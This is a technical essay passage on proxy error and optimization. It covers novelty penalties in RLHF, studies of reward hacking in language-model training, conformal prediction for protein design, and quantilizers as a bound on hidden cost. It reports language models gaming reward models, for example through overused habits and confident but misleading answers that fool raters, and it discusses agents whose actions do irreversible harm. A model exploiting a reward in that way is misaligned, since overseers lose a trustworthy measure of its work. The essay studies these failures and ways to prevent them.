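A novelty penalty can't correct errors on familiar options. The example with five possible outputs in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows this because its two proxies differ mainly in where their largest errors are. The paper doesn't apply a novelty penalty, but we can easily add one using its numbers. In the table, α is the natural logarithm of how many times rarer an output is than the most common one, and λ is 0.1.

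| Output | Probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy A with penalty | Proxy B | Proxy B with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.10 | −0.36 |

Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, so e comes first without a penalty. With the penalty, the best output, c, comes first for any λ between about 0.08 and 0.56. Proxy B overrates the most common output, a. This output has zero penalty, so it stays first for every λ, and its lead grows as λ increases.

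The paper uses another small example to show that distance alone doesn't determine how much harm a proxy does. Three outputs are equally likely, and the proxy overrates one of them by 1 point, so the average proxy error is 0.33. Raising the share of one of the other outputs to 70% is a large change, but it lowers the average error to 0.15. Raising the overrated output's share to 40% is a much smaller change, but it raises the average error to 0.40.

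### Training against the penalized score

Best-of-N can only choose among answers that a fixed language model writes. Training is a harder test of a penalty, because the language model can learn to write answers that the reward model overrates and that have a low α. Yu and colleagues tested caution only in best-of-N, but other researchers have trained agents against similar penalties.

The idea appeared earlier in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try actions itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) proposed subtracting a novelty bonus from the reward instead of adding it. The paper calls random network distillation the natural choice for this bonus but uses the error of an autoencoder instead. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) returned to random networks, and Yu and colleagues count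 its results as positive.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, found that the usual prediction error often doesn't distinguish well between familiar and unfamiliar cases. They improved it by having the predictor learn from several random networks, and the improved error worked well as a penalty on standard offline tasks. However, the main danger in those tasks is that the agent misjudges actions missing from its training data, which is a different problem from a reward that measures the wrong thing.

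Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report the closest test with language models in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. They measure how far each new answer's features are from those of answers written before reinforcement learning, relative to the usual spread in each direction. They train the language model on the reward minus a multiple of this distance.

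GPT-4 judged the comparisons. On prompts that test whether a model avoids harmful answers, Llama2-7B trained with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3% against a version trained on the same reward model without the penalty. On prompts that test helpfulness, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%. Training on a standard reward model without a penalty led to a marked decline in the later stages. Using the new reward model and the penalty together largely prevented this decline.

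These results show that a distance penalty can remain useful when the language model trains against it. But Miao and colleagues had no true scores, so the evidence depends on GPT-4's judgment. They also used GPT-4 to identify reward hacking from a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution and repetition. Both checks could have missed a new kind of exploit.

Miao and colleagues also found that exploits were outliers in the features of their own reward model but not reliably in those of a standard one. Yu and colleagues used a standard reward model's features and still got good results in best-of-N. The link between unfamiliarity and error therefore seems to depend on the features and the kind of optimization, so designers can't assume it will carry over to a new setting.

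Other methods adjust the reward during training without measuring distance from typical answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward in proportion to uncertainty in the reward model's estimate and uncertainty about people's preferences. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, penalize specific habits as they appear. Every five training steps, a large language model examines 32 recent answers and may write one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model then checks every answer for the listed habits, and the answer loses half a point for each one found.

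Baldo and colleagues trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing, and used outside benchmarks to estimate quality. In counselling, training on the reward model alone raised the benchmark score to a peak of 3.69 before it fell to 3.37. With the penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In creative writing, the score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8 without penalties, and peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5 with them. Training without penalties also led the model to begin about 60% of counselling replies with "Okay" and to use the word "galactic" in almost every story.

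The method can penalize a habit only after the habit has appeared in several answers. This delay is tolerable for an overused word but would be unacceptable for an error that does serious damage the first time.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the counselling reward model itself. To its original set of about 30,000 comparisons, they added about 15,000 that favoured good answers over ones with the discovered habits. The new reward model was 78.6% accurate on test comparisons, compared with 78.5% for the old one. When they trained a language model on it without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell. Their method found mostly different habits under the new reward model.

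## Protein design: reweighting old measurements and taking new ones

Protein engineers can try to learn a proxy's errors under much better conditions than reward model developers can, because a laboratory can make the proteins an algorithm proposes and measure how good they are.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Engineers swap some of them to improve a property such as brightness or the ability to speed up a chemical reaction, and they call this property fitness. Varying just five positions gives 20^5 (3.2 million) variants, but a laboratory may have time to measure only a few hundred. Engineers therefore train a predictor on the proteins they have measured and use it to predict the fitness of the rest. The predicted fitness is the proxy, and we can treat the measured fitness as the true value.

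Many design algorithms sample new proteins at random but favour those with high predicted fitness. A common rule makes a protein's probability proportional to e^(β × predicted fitness), where β is again the selection pressure. Suppose good proteins have a fitness of about 1.5 and poor ones are near zero. At β = 6, the algorithm is about 8,000 times as likely to sample a protein with a predicted fitness of 1.5 as one with a predicted fitness of zero, whether or not the predictions are right.

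### Designs that follow the predictor's errors

The winner's curse can build up across the parts of a design. Suppose an engineer estimates the effects of 100 mutations, none of which does anything, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the engineer picks five mutations at random, the predicted gain for the protein is typically wrong by about 2 points. If the engineer picks the five that look best, the predicted gain is about 10 points, while the real gain is still zero. If the engineer repeated the measurements, other mutations would look best and the design would change.

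Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this dependence feedback covariate shift. The training data influence which proteins the algorithm proposes, but not the fitness of any given protein, which nature determines.

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves that a predictor can account for nearly all the variation in fitness and still rank the worst candidate first.

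### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns past errors into an interval without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. Suppose an engineer trains a predictor, then measures 99 further proteins and records how far off each prediction was. If the next protein comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which would make it no larger than the 90th smallest past error. If the engineer uses that past error as the margin on both sides of the new prediction, the interval contains the true fitness at least 90% of the time.

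Designed proteins come from a different source, so this argument fails for them. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) repair it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* for cases where the density ratio is known. This ratio is how many times more likely a protein is under the design algorithm than under the process that supplied the measured proteins. Their method weights each past error by its protein's density ratio. The new design also gets a weight, but its error is unknown, so the method treats that error as infinite. The margin is the smallest past error that, together with all smaller ones, carries at least 90% of the total weight.

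The table shows what happens if all 99 past errors have a weight of 1.

| Weight of the new design | Its share of the total weight | Margin for a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90th smallest past error |
| 5 | 4.8% | 94th smallest past error |
| 11 | 10% | Largest past error |
| 12 | 10.8% | Infinite |

A design with weight w carries w/(99 + w) of the total weight, which exceeds 10% when w is above 11. The past errors then carry less than 90% of the weight, so no finite margin is enough. An infinite margin correctly reflects the data, because the 99 measurements can't limit the error for such a design, though the predictor may happen to be accurate there. A finite margin requires at least 9w past errors of weight 1, or 9,000 for a design with weight 1,000.

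The school district's eight-hour plan is a more extreme case. If ordinary plans never have more than three hours of practice, the density ratio at eight hours is infinite, and no number of ordinary plans would produce a finite interval.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time on data from the same source, but only 82.2% of the time after the researchers shifted the conditions. Weighting restored the figure to 90.8%. The results varied more from one random split of the data to the next, because weighting makes the interval depend on fewer measurements. A common estimate of the effective number is

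(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose 990 of 1,000 proteins have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 90.1. This formula then gives the 1,000 measurements an effective sample size of about 12.

The 90% is also an average over all designs. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the density ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. These figures imply that about 1% of designs fall in that region, so the intervals could miss all of them and still reach 90% overall. *Beyond Heuristics* similarly warns that intervals for predicted chemical properties may be too wide for drug-like compounds and too narrow for environmental contaminants.

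Further selection can break the guarantee. Suppose an engineer computes intervals for 1,000 designs and makes the protein whose interval has the highest lower end. About 100 of the intervals may miss the true fitness, and those that lie entirely above it are more likely to be chosen. *Reliable algorithm selection for machine learning-guided design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) points out that conformal prediction offers no guarantee for designs chosen because of their intervals. The weights correct for which designs the algorithm tends to propose, but not for the engineer's later choice among them.

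### What happened in tests on proteins

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the design distribution doesn't depend on the data used to compute the interval. An engineer with plenty of measurements can satisfy this assumption by keeping some out of the training set and using those for the interval. Fannjiang and colleagues also developed a version for small data sets, which uses every measurement both to train the model and to compute the interval. An engineer would take the following steps to decide whether a fitness y belongs in a design's interval.

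1. Add the design to the data as if its fitness were y.
2. Leave out each protein in turn, train the predictor on the rest, and record its error on the protein left out.
3. Weight that error by the density ratio that the protein would have if the algorithm designed proteins with this retrained predictor.
4. Keep y if the design's own error is no larger than the weighted 90th percentile.

The method treats each measured protein in turn as the new design and weights it to account for how the other data would have led the algorithm to propose it.

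Their first experiment, published in 2022, used two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Another group had measured all 8,192 combinations of those differences, so the researchers could look up the fitness of any design. They trained on 96, 192 or 384 proteins and aimed for 90% intervals. The intervals contained the measured fitness about 90% of the time, and never more than 92.4%. However, with 96 proteins and β at 4 or 6, or 192 proteins and β at 6, many intervals were valid but uninformative because they covered the whole range of fitness in the data.

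The intervals could still help an engineer choose β. For red fluorescence, predicted fitness kept rising as β increased, so the predictions alone gave no reason to stop at β = 2. Above that value, however, the intervals widened so quickly that fewer of them lay entirely above the fitness of one of the original proteins. For blue fluorescence, raising β to 6 kept helping.

The second experiment used far more data, about 8.5 million variants of the shell of a virus that carries genes into cells for gene therapy. Fitness was the shell's ability to assemble and package its genetic material. Fannjiang and colleagues could calculate the density ratios because both the original and the designed variants came from known probabilities for each DNA letter at each position. They trained a neural network on most of the data and used 10,000 other variants to build the intervals. Coverage stayed very close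 to 90% for every β from 1 to 7. Almost no intervals were infinite up to β = 4, but more than 17% were infinite at β = 7.

In *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, Jonkers and Ziegel (2026) repeated the virus test with methods that put a band around a whole probability distribution for a protein's fitness. The weighted methods had close to 90% coverage, while the unweighted ones fell short. At β = 7, the effective number of measurements dropped sharply and the bands became much wider. They also account for errors in estimated density ratios by letting each weight vary within a range. In a separate simulation, 90% intervals contained the true value 83% to 88% of the time without weights, 91% to 94% with estimated weights, and 95% to 97% when the intervals also allowed for errors in the weights.

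Fannjiang and Park address an engineer's more practical question of which design algorithm to use. Instead of an interval for each protein, they estimate the mean fitness of everything an algorithm would propose, as

mean prediction for the designs − mean of (density ratio × proxy error) over held-out proteins.

For example, suppose an algorithm's designs have a mean prediction of 2. Among the held-out proteins, 99% have a density ratio of 0.5 and a mean proxy error of 0.1, and the other 1% have a ratio of 50.5 and a mean proxy error of 2. The ordinary average error is about 0.12, but the average weighted by density ratio is about 1.06. Subtracting the weighted average from the mean prediction gives an estimate of 0.94 for the designs, whereas subtracting the ordinary average would give 1.88.

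They then accept an algorithm only if the estimate is convincingly above the engineer's target, and they require stronger evidence when there are more algorithms to choose from. Their main test used the protein GB1, for which every variant at four positions has a known fitness. They considered 101 levels of selection pressure and allowed a 10% chance of accepting any level that missed the target. For most targets, trusting the predictions alone led to such a mistake in every trial, and so did a method that first calibrated the predictions on 5,000 ordinary proteins. This is direct evidence that calibration on ordinary options need not carry over to selected ones. Fannjiang and Park's own method stayed below 10% for every target, though it failed to accept any level more often as the targets became more ambitious. A version based on conformal prediction never accepted anything.

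A second test, on RNA molecules, required estimating the density ratios. The error rate then rose above 10% but stayed much lower than with the predictions alone, and the mistaken choices came close to the target. Old measurements can therefore supply an error model that is calibrated under selection if some of them resemble the designs and the density ratios are accurate.

Uncertainty estimates without such a correction do less well. Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*, compared seven methods on eight prediction tasks and found that none was best overall. Neural network ensembles were often among the most accurate neural methods but also among the worst calibrated. On the tasks that differed most from the training data, most methods' uncertainty estimates had almost no correlation with the size of their errors, so they were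 little help in deciding which intervals to widen.

### New measurements in rounds

When the old data can't bound the error, a laboratory can measure the designs themselves. Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* with an enzyme that makes two forms of a product, only one of which they wanted. They picked five positions where mutations affect one another. Combining the best single mutations, which a predictor that adds up separate effects would recommend, didn't produce a good enzyme.

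They instead measured 216 random variants, trained an ensemble of neural networks, and used it to choose 90 more. Nearly a third of those beat the best of the first 216. They retrained the ensemble and chose another 90. The yield of the wanted form rose from 12% to 93% after they had measured about 0.01% of the possible variants. None of the mutations in the final enzyme had looked clearly useful on its own.

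Measuring the designs is more effective than measuring more random proteins because random samples can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the predictor overrates a feature that 0.1% of proteins have. A random sample of 1,000 proteins has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of including none with that feature. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 3,000.

Further optimization can make the same feature common. If the feature adds 1.5 points to a protein's predicted fitness and all other predictions are equal, its share of the designs is 2% at β = 2, 29% at β = 4 and 89% at β = 6. At a 29% share, ten measured designs have a 97% chance of including at least one with the feature. This makes the error much easier to find, but only because more of the designs contain it.

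### Why a refit can lead to another error

After a measurement corrects the prediction for the top-ranked protein, a different protein ranks first, and the predictor may overrate that one too. Suppose a predictor wrongly ranks 200 proteins above the best one. If each measurement corrects only the prediction for the protein measured, an engineer who always tests the top-ranked protein will test all 200 before reaching the best. If the 200 proteins form ten groups, and one measurement can expose the error shared by a whole group, ten tests are enough to correct the predictions for all 200.

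A refit can also create errors. Suppose two mutations improve an enzyme only when they occur together. A predictor that adds up separate effects, when refit on data that includes the improved enzyme, will assign part of the improvement to each mutation. It will then overestimate the performance of proteins that have just one of them.

Rounds should nevertheless converge on the best protein if there are finitely many proteins, measurements are exact, and the engineer has an upper limit on each protein's fitness that is never too low. The engineer always measures the protein with the highest limit, then lowers that limit to the measured fitness. Eventually the protein with the highest limit will be one the engineer has already measured. Its fitness equals its limit, which is at least as high as every other protein's limit, so no other protein can be fitter.

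Bayesian optimization uses a statistical model to set such limits. *Artificial intelligence-aided protein engineering* notes that one version, which uses a model called a Gaussian process, has a good theoretical rate of convergence. Fannjiang and Park add that such convergence results concern an unlimited number of rounds and depend on regularity conditions, which restrict how fitness can vary between proteins. Some restriction is necessary in practice, because measuring all 3.2 million variants at 90 per round would take more than 35,000 rounds. Each measurement therefore has to provide information about many similar proteins.

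Greedy search, which always measures the proteins with the highest predictions, doesn't have the same guarantee. It exposes proteins that the predictor overrates, but it may never test one that the predictor underrates. This may matter little in practice, since in simulated searches by Greenman and colleagues, methods that took uncertainty into account usually beat random choice but never beat greedy search. Much of the benefit may therefore come from measuring the proposals and retraining, even when the uncertainty estimates are poor. Demski points out that a learner becomes calibrated only on the kinds of cases it has met, but this is less of a problem here because each round supplies more of the extreme cases.

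### Reward models updated during training

Protein engineers can learn from their mistakes because measurements are cheap enough to repeat, bad designs do no harm in the laboratory, and the results are trustworthy. Developers who update a reward model while training a language model may lack one or more of these advantages.

Limited resources are the most familiar obstacle. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, say that retraining the whole reward model at every iteration takes too much computation. Their method updates only a small part of the model at each training step and collects no new human labels. For each prompt, it trains the reward model to prefer the answer that the current reward model scores highest over the one it scores lowest. The reward model also receives the language model's internal features, which helps it follow changes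 in the answers. On a standard dialogue benchmark, this raised the win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% over ordinary training.

The features may well contain useful information about quality, but the new training pairs contain no new judgments, so training on them can keep the reward model up to date with the answers without teaching it where it is wrong. If the reward model gives a padded answer 8 points and a better, plain answer 5, the method labels the padded answer the winner. A laboratory doing the same would be training its predictor on the predictor's own guesses.

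Human labels would supply new judgments, but people make mistakes too. Random mistakes have a limited effect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer an answer that is 1 point better 73% of the time. If they chose at random in a fifth of the comparisons, they would still prefer it about 68% of the time, so enough labels would reveal the right order.

Misleading answers are a harder problem. Suppose an answer is worse than the alternative, but its confident tone makes it seem 1 point better. Raters will prefer the worse answer 73% of the time, and collecting more labels will only measure that 73% more precisely. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president and advised checking recent sources, while the other answer only named Jacob Zuma. A rater who didn't know the facts might have made the same choice because the first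 answer was longer and sounded more careful.

A rater who is reliable on ordinary answers may also become less reliable during training, because a language model rewarded for answers people approve of can drift toward answers they misjudge. The rater's judgment is then a proxy too, and the four steps of the original argument apply to it. Using known answers can avoid this problem, as it did for Rentschler and Roberts, but many tasks have no known answers.

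Laboratory measurements can be proxies too. The virus experiments measured packaging, but a shell that packages genes well may still fail to enter the right cells. Measuring packaging is useful because gene therapy requires it, but repeated rounds of measurement would converge on good packaging and not necessarily on a good treatment.

The remaining requirement is that a mistake does little harm. A failed protein wastes some materials, and a bad answer that only a rater sees usually wastes a little time. But the developers of an agent that can delete records or send money may get the label only after damage they can't undo. If 0.1% of the agent's actions did such damage, the chance of at least one in the first 1,000 would be 63%. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Conformal Policy Control* that an agent that causes harm may have to go offline, which also ends its learning.

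Prinster and colleagues' method aims to keep the risk acceptable from the beginning. It starts with a policy, or way of choosing actions, that is already safe enough and, like a quantilizer, caps how many times likelier a new policy can make any action. The cap starts low and rises step by step, because picking the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate. At each step, the method estimates the risk by reweighting the harm seen in past actions and counting the next action as if it were the worst possible. It stops raising the cap when this estimate would exceed the risk that the user is willing to accept.

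They tested the method on a language model that proposed sequences in an artificial version of molecular design. Without a cap, more than 80% of the proposals were soon infeasible. A moderate cap reduced that share and also led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer tests.

The guarantee applies to average harm. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that it also requires exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues have to approximate in practice. Even with exact weights, a tolerance of 0.1% would permit an average of 1,000 harmful actions per million. That rate may be acceptable when the harm is a useless sequence, but not when a single action can do lasting damage.

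## The quantilizer's guarantee from average error on ordinary actions

Like Prinster and colleagues' method, a quantilizer caps how many times likelier it can make any action. Its designers need to know only a limit on the proxy's average error over ordinary actions. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, illustrates the problem using an agent that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

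A quantilizer has a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the base distribution's proportions. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it turns into a maximizer limited to actions the base distribution includes.

Suppose the school district's base distribution is the set of lesson plans that teachers across the country have used, 1% of which have eight hours of practice papers a week. The district knows that the written test overrates every plan by at least 2 points, so it subtracts 2 from each written mark and uses the result as its proxy. The remaining proxy error is the plan's hidden cost. The second hypothesis about the oral mark is true, but the district doesn't know this.

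| Weekly hours of practice | Share of base distribution | Corrected written mark | Oral mark | Hidden cost | Chance under a 10% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 58 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 62 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 66 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9% | 70 | 70 | 0 | 90% |
| 8 | 1% | 90 | 40 | 50 | 10% |

The top 10% of the base distribution consists of the three-hour and eight-hour plans. One in ten of those is an eight-hour plan, so a 10% quantilizer picks eight hours 10% of the time and three hours otherwise. Its average oral mark is 67, compared with 61.7 for a plan drawn from the base distribution and 40 for a district that maximizes the written mark.

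### The cost bound

Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. For an action inside the top fraction, the quantilizer divides p(a) by q so that the probabilities add up to one. An action below the top fraction gets zero, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

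average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (average cost under the base distribution)/q.

If the average cost under the base distribution is at most k, the quantilizer's average cost is therefore at most k/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves a slightly more general version. A 10% quantilizer's average cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 1% quantilizer's is at most 100 times. In the district's case, k is 0.5 points and q is 10%, so the limit is 5 points. The quantilizer's average cost equals this limit because it incurs a cost of 50 points a tenth of the time.

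The proof assumes nothing about which actions are costly or how cost relates to the proxy. The costs may be heavy-tailed, or they may all fall on the highest-scoring actions, as they do in the table. The district doesn't have to decide between its two hypotheses or estimate the error at eight hours. It only needs to know that the average hidden cost of ordinary plans is at most half a point.

The cap also limits the total probability of whole classes of actions. MIRI considers the objection that an agent seeking a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. If actions that build a maximizer have a total probability of one in a million under the base distribution, a 1% quantilizer takes them at most one time in ten thousand.

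### Why settling on one action gives no such bound

A maximizer can also have a guarantee, but it requires much stronger knowledge of the proxy's error. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, if the proxy is within ε of the true value for every available policy, a maximizer loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy. The policy it picks is worth at least its proxy score minus ε. That score is at least as high as the best policy's proxy score, which is at least the best policy's true value minus ε. The bound ε must hold for unfamiliar policies as well as ordinary ones.

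A limit on the average error allows much larger errors on individual actions. The proxy can overrate an action with base probability p by k/p without pushing the average error above k. With k at 0.5, that is 50 points for an action that makes up 1% of the base distribution and 500,000 points for one that makes up a millionth of it. If the base distribution never includes the action, the limit places no bound on the error. A maximizer may pick any of these actions every time.

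Milder rules have the same problem if they always choose one rare action. Carey points out that this applies to algorithms that choose the action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour. If the actions form a continuum and each has probability zero, the hidden harm from the chosen action can be arbitrarily large, however heavily the algorithm weights similarity.

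Among rules that guarantee an average cost of at most k/q wherever the hidden cost lies, the quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score. Suppose another rule gives some action a probability above p(a)/q. If all the hidden cost lay on that action, at k/p(a), the base average would be k but the rule's average cost would exceed k/q. A rule with the guarantee must therefore keep every action's probability at or below p(a)/q. Under that limit, the average proxy score is highest when the top-ranked action gets its full p(a)/q, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is how the quantilizer assigns them.

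In the LessWrong discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end*, one participant asks why a quantilizer doesn't also skip the top of the ranking and sample between, say, the 90th and 99th percentiles. In the district's table, this rule would always pick three hours and get an oral mark of 70, which is better than the quantilizer's 67. But a district that knows only k can't tell that the overrated plans are the eight-hour ones. The three-hour plans might be overrated instead, by up to 0.5/0.09, or about 5.6 points. Always picking three hours therefore guarantees an average of only 64.4, while the quantilizer guarantees 67. Cutting off the top is a good idea for someone who knows that the errors are concentrated there, but that knowledge is already a partial error model.

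### Choosing q against an adversary

Reducing q raises the average proxy score but also the limit on the hidden cost. With k at 0.5, the district's options are as follows.

| q | Average corrected written mark | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average oral mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.2 | 0.5 | 61.7 |
| 30% | 68 | 1.7 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 72 | 5 | 67 |
| 5% | 74 | 10 | 64 |
| 1% | 90 | 50 | 40 |

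Taylor showed how to find the best q by imagining a game. An agent has a proxy g and knows that g differs from the true value f by at most k on average over the base distribution. The agent chooses a probability for each action, and an adversary then picks the worst f within that bound. The adversary never sets f above g, because that would help the agent and use up some of the allowed error. In this game, the true value is therefore g minus an unknown amount that is never negative and averages at most k over the base distribution.

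One thing the adversary can do is cap the true value at a level t. Actions with proxy scores below t are worth their scores, and all the others are worth exactly t. The hidden cost is then max(g − t, 0), and the adversary picks the t at which

base average of max(g − t, 0) = k.

Under this cap, no action is worth more than t, so no rule can guarantee more than t. The quantilizer that takes the actions with scores above t guarantees exactly that much. Let q be their share of the base distribution. Together they account for all of the average excess k while making up only a fraction q of the distribution, so their own average excess over t is k/q. The quantilizer's average proxy score is therefore t + k/q. By the cost bound, its average hidden cost is at most k/q wherever the adversary puts it. Its average true value is at least

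(t + k/q) − k/q = t.

For the district, t is 67. Capping the true value at 67 lowers it by 3 points for the three-hour plans and 23 points for the eight-hour plans, so the average reduction over the base distribution is 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 23 = 0.5 points. The 10% quantilizer had the best guarantee in the table because plans that score above 67 make up 10% of the base distribution.

The base average of max(g − t, 0) is also simple to calculate when the proxy scores of ordinary actions have a standard normal distribution. It equals φ(t) − t × q, where φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t and q is the probability of a score above t.

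| Average error k | Best q | Average proxy score | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average true value t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.083 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.0085 | 2.3% | 2.37 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.00038 | 0.13% | 3.28 | 0.28 | 3 |

If an agent's designers can show that the average error k is at most 0.083, the agent should sample from the top 16% of ordinary actions, which gives a guarantee of 1. If they can lower that limit to 0.0085, the agent can sample from the top 2.3% and the guarantee rises to 2. A lower limit on the average error thus permits harder optimization, but each further gain requires a proportionally larger reduction. Raising the guarantee from 1 to 2 requires a limit about ten times smaller, and raising it from 2 to 3 requires one about 22 times smaller again.

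Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, which is worth zero. With normally distributed scores, an agent that knows only that k is at most 0.5 can't guarantee a positive value with any q, so it should do nothing.

### Other facts about average error

The best rule can change if the designers know something else about the errors. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen considers an agent that has a probability distribution for each policy's true value instead of a single score. Its designers have tested these distributions on ordinary policies and have a limit on their average loss, which is high when the distributions give the true values little probability. Against an adversary, the best rule is often still a quantilizer, but sometimes the best rule leaves out the highest-ranked policies because their estimates are too noisy. The agent can tell from its distributions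 which estimates are noisy, but a quantilizer doesn't have this information.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a known correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy, which plays the part of the base distribution. They train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has this correlation. If both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the agent is guaranteed to improve on that policy by at least

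r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(v − m²),

where m is the agent's average proxy reward and v is the variance of the density ratio between its behaviour and the reference policy's.

We can apply this formula to the quantilizers in the last table. With a correlation of 0.9, the one that samples from the top 16% is guaranteed an improvement of 0.62. For the one that samples from the top 2.3%, the formula gives −0.53, so it might do worse than the reference policy. Nothing constrains Liu, Sun and Zheng's adversary where the reference policy never goes, because the correlation there could be anything. Knowing a correlation therefore gives no guarantee for an agent that goes there, and neither does knowing k.

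### Compared with a fitted error model

A fitted error model must be accurate for the options the optimizer chooses. The quantilizer instead needs one number, k, which describes the ordinary actions that designers can observe most easily. Like the quantilizer, weighted conformal prediction relies on a density ratio, but it uses the individual errors of measured proteins, so it can give an interval for a particular design. The quantilizer's guarantee covers only the average over its random choices.

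Someone with a good error model gets much less true value by using a quantilizer instead. With the 10,000-option pool as the base distribution, and underrated options counted as having zero error, the proxy overrates options by 0.41 on average. The best quantilizer for k = 0.41 samples from the top 40% of the pool and guarantees an average true value of 0.37, though it actually gets about 0.7. An optimizer that knows which options are badly measured gets 2.7, and even the one that relies on the pooled variance and picks the wrong option gets 0.8.

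The quantilizer does much better than picking the top scorer when a few errors are enormous. Suppose the 100 badly measured options keep their scores, but each is worth 30 points less than before. The top scorer is then worth about −29 on average. The same 40% quantilizer still gets about 0.3, because it picks one of the 100 only about 1% of the time. An optimizer built to avoid those options still gets 2.7.

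In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind expect quantilizers to perform significantly worse because the method restricts an agent's planning and actions uniformly. They don't expect the safety benefit to justify that loss. A participant in the LessWrong discussion similarly objects that a task such as curing cancer requires the agent to do something people are unlikely to do, so it can't succeed if its designers restrict it to likely actions.

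The same discussion includes a case where randomizing is unnecessary. If the designers know the distributions of the true value and the error, they can calculate which proxy score has the highest expected true value and always take an action with that score. The *AISC team report* works through an example in which the true values have a standard deviation of 1 and each action's error is normal with its own randomly drawn standard deviation, which averages about 3.3. The best scores are fairly close to zero, and at very high scores the expected true value falls back toward zero.

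An agent with this knowledge would do better than a quantilizer. But according to the LessWrong discussion, the best percentile can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions. The same sensitivity appeared in the 10,000-option pool when the optimizer underestimated the share of badly measured options. The case for the quantilizer is strongest when designers know the average error on ordinary actions but have no trustworthy account of how the errors vary.

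### Whether a Bayesian could adopt the capped model

The derivation of the best q may seem to make quantilizers unnecessary, because a Bayesian could adopt the adversary's choice as her error model and maximize expected value as usual. Under this model, an action's true value equals its proxy score up to t and equals t for any higher score. She would then expect to get t, the same amount that the quantilizer guarantees.

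However, believing the capped model doesn't give the district a reason to behave like a quantilizer. Under that model, the three-hour and eight-hour plans are both worth 67, so the district could pick eight hours every time and still maximize expected value. If it also suspects that the true value rises even slightly with the written mark above 67, it will always pick eight hours, just as the naive maximizer does.

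The capped model was the adversary's best choice against an agent that spreads its probability in the quantilizer's proportions. Once the agent settles on one plan, a different true value is worse for it. The whole allowance of 0.5 could fall on the eight-hour plans, lowering their value to 40. If the district always picks three hours, the allowance could fall on the three-hour plans instead and lower their value to 64.4.

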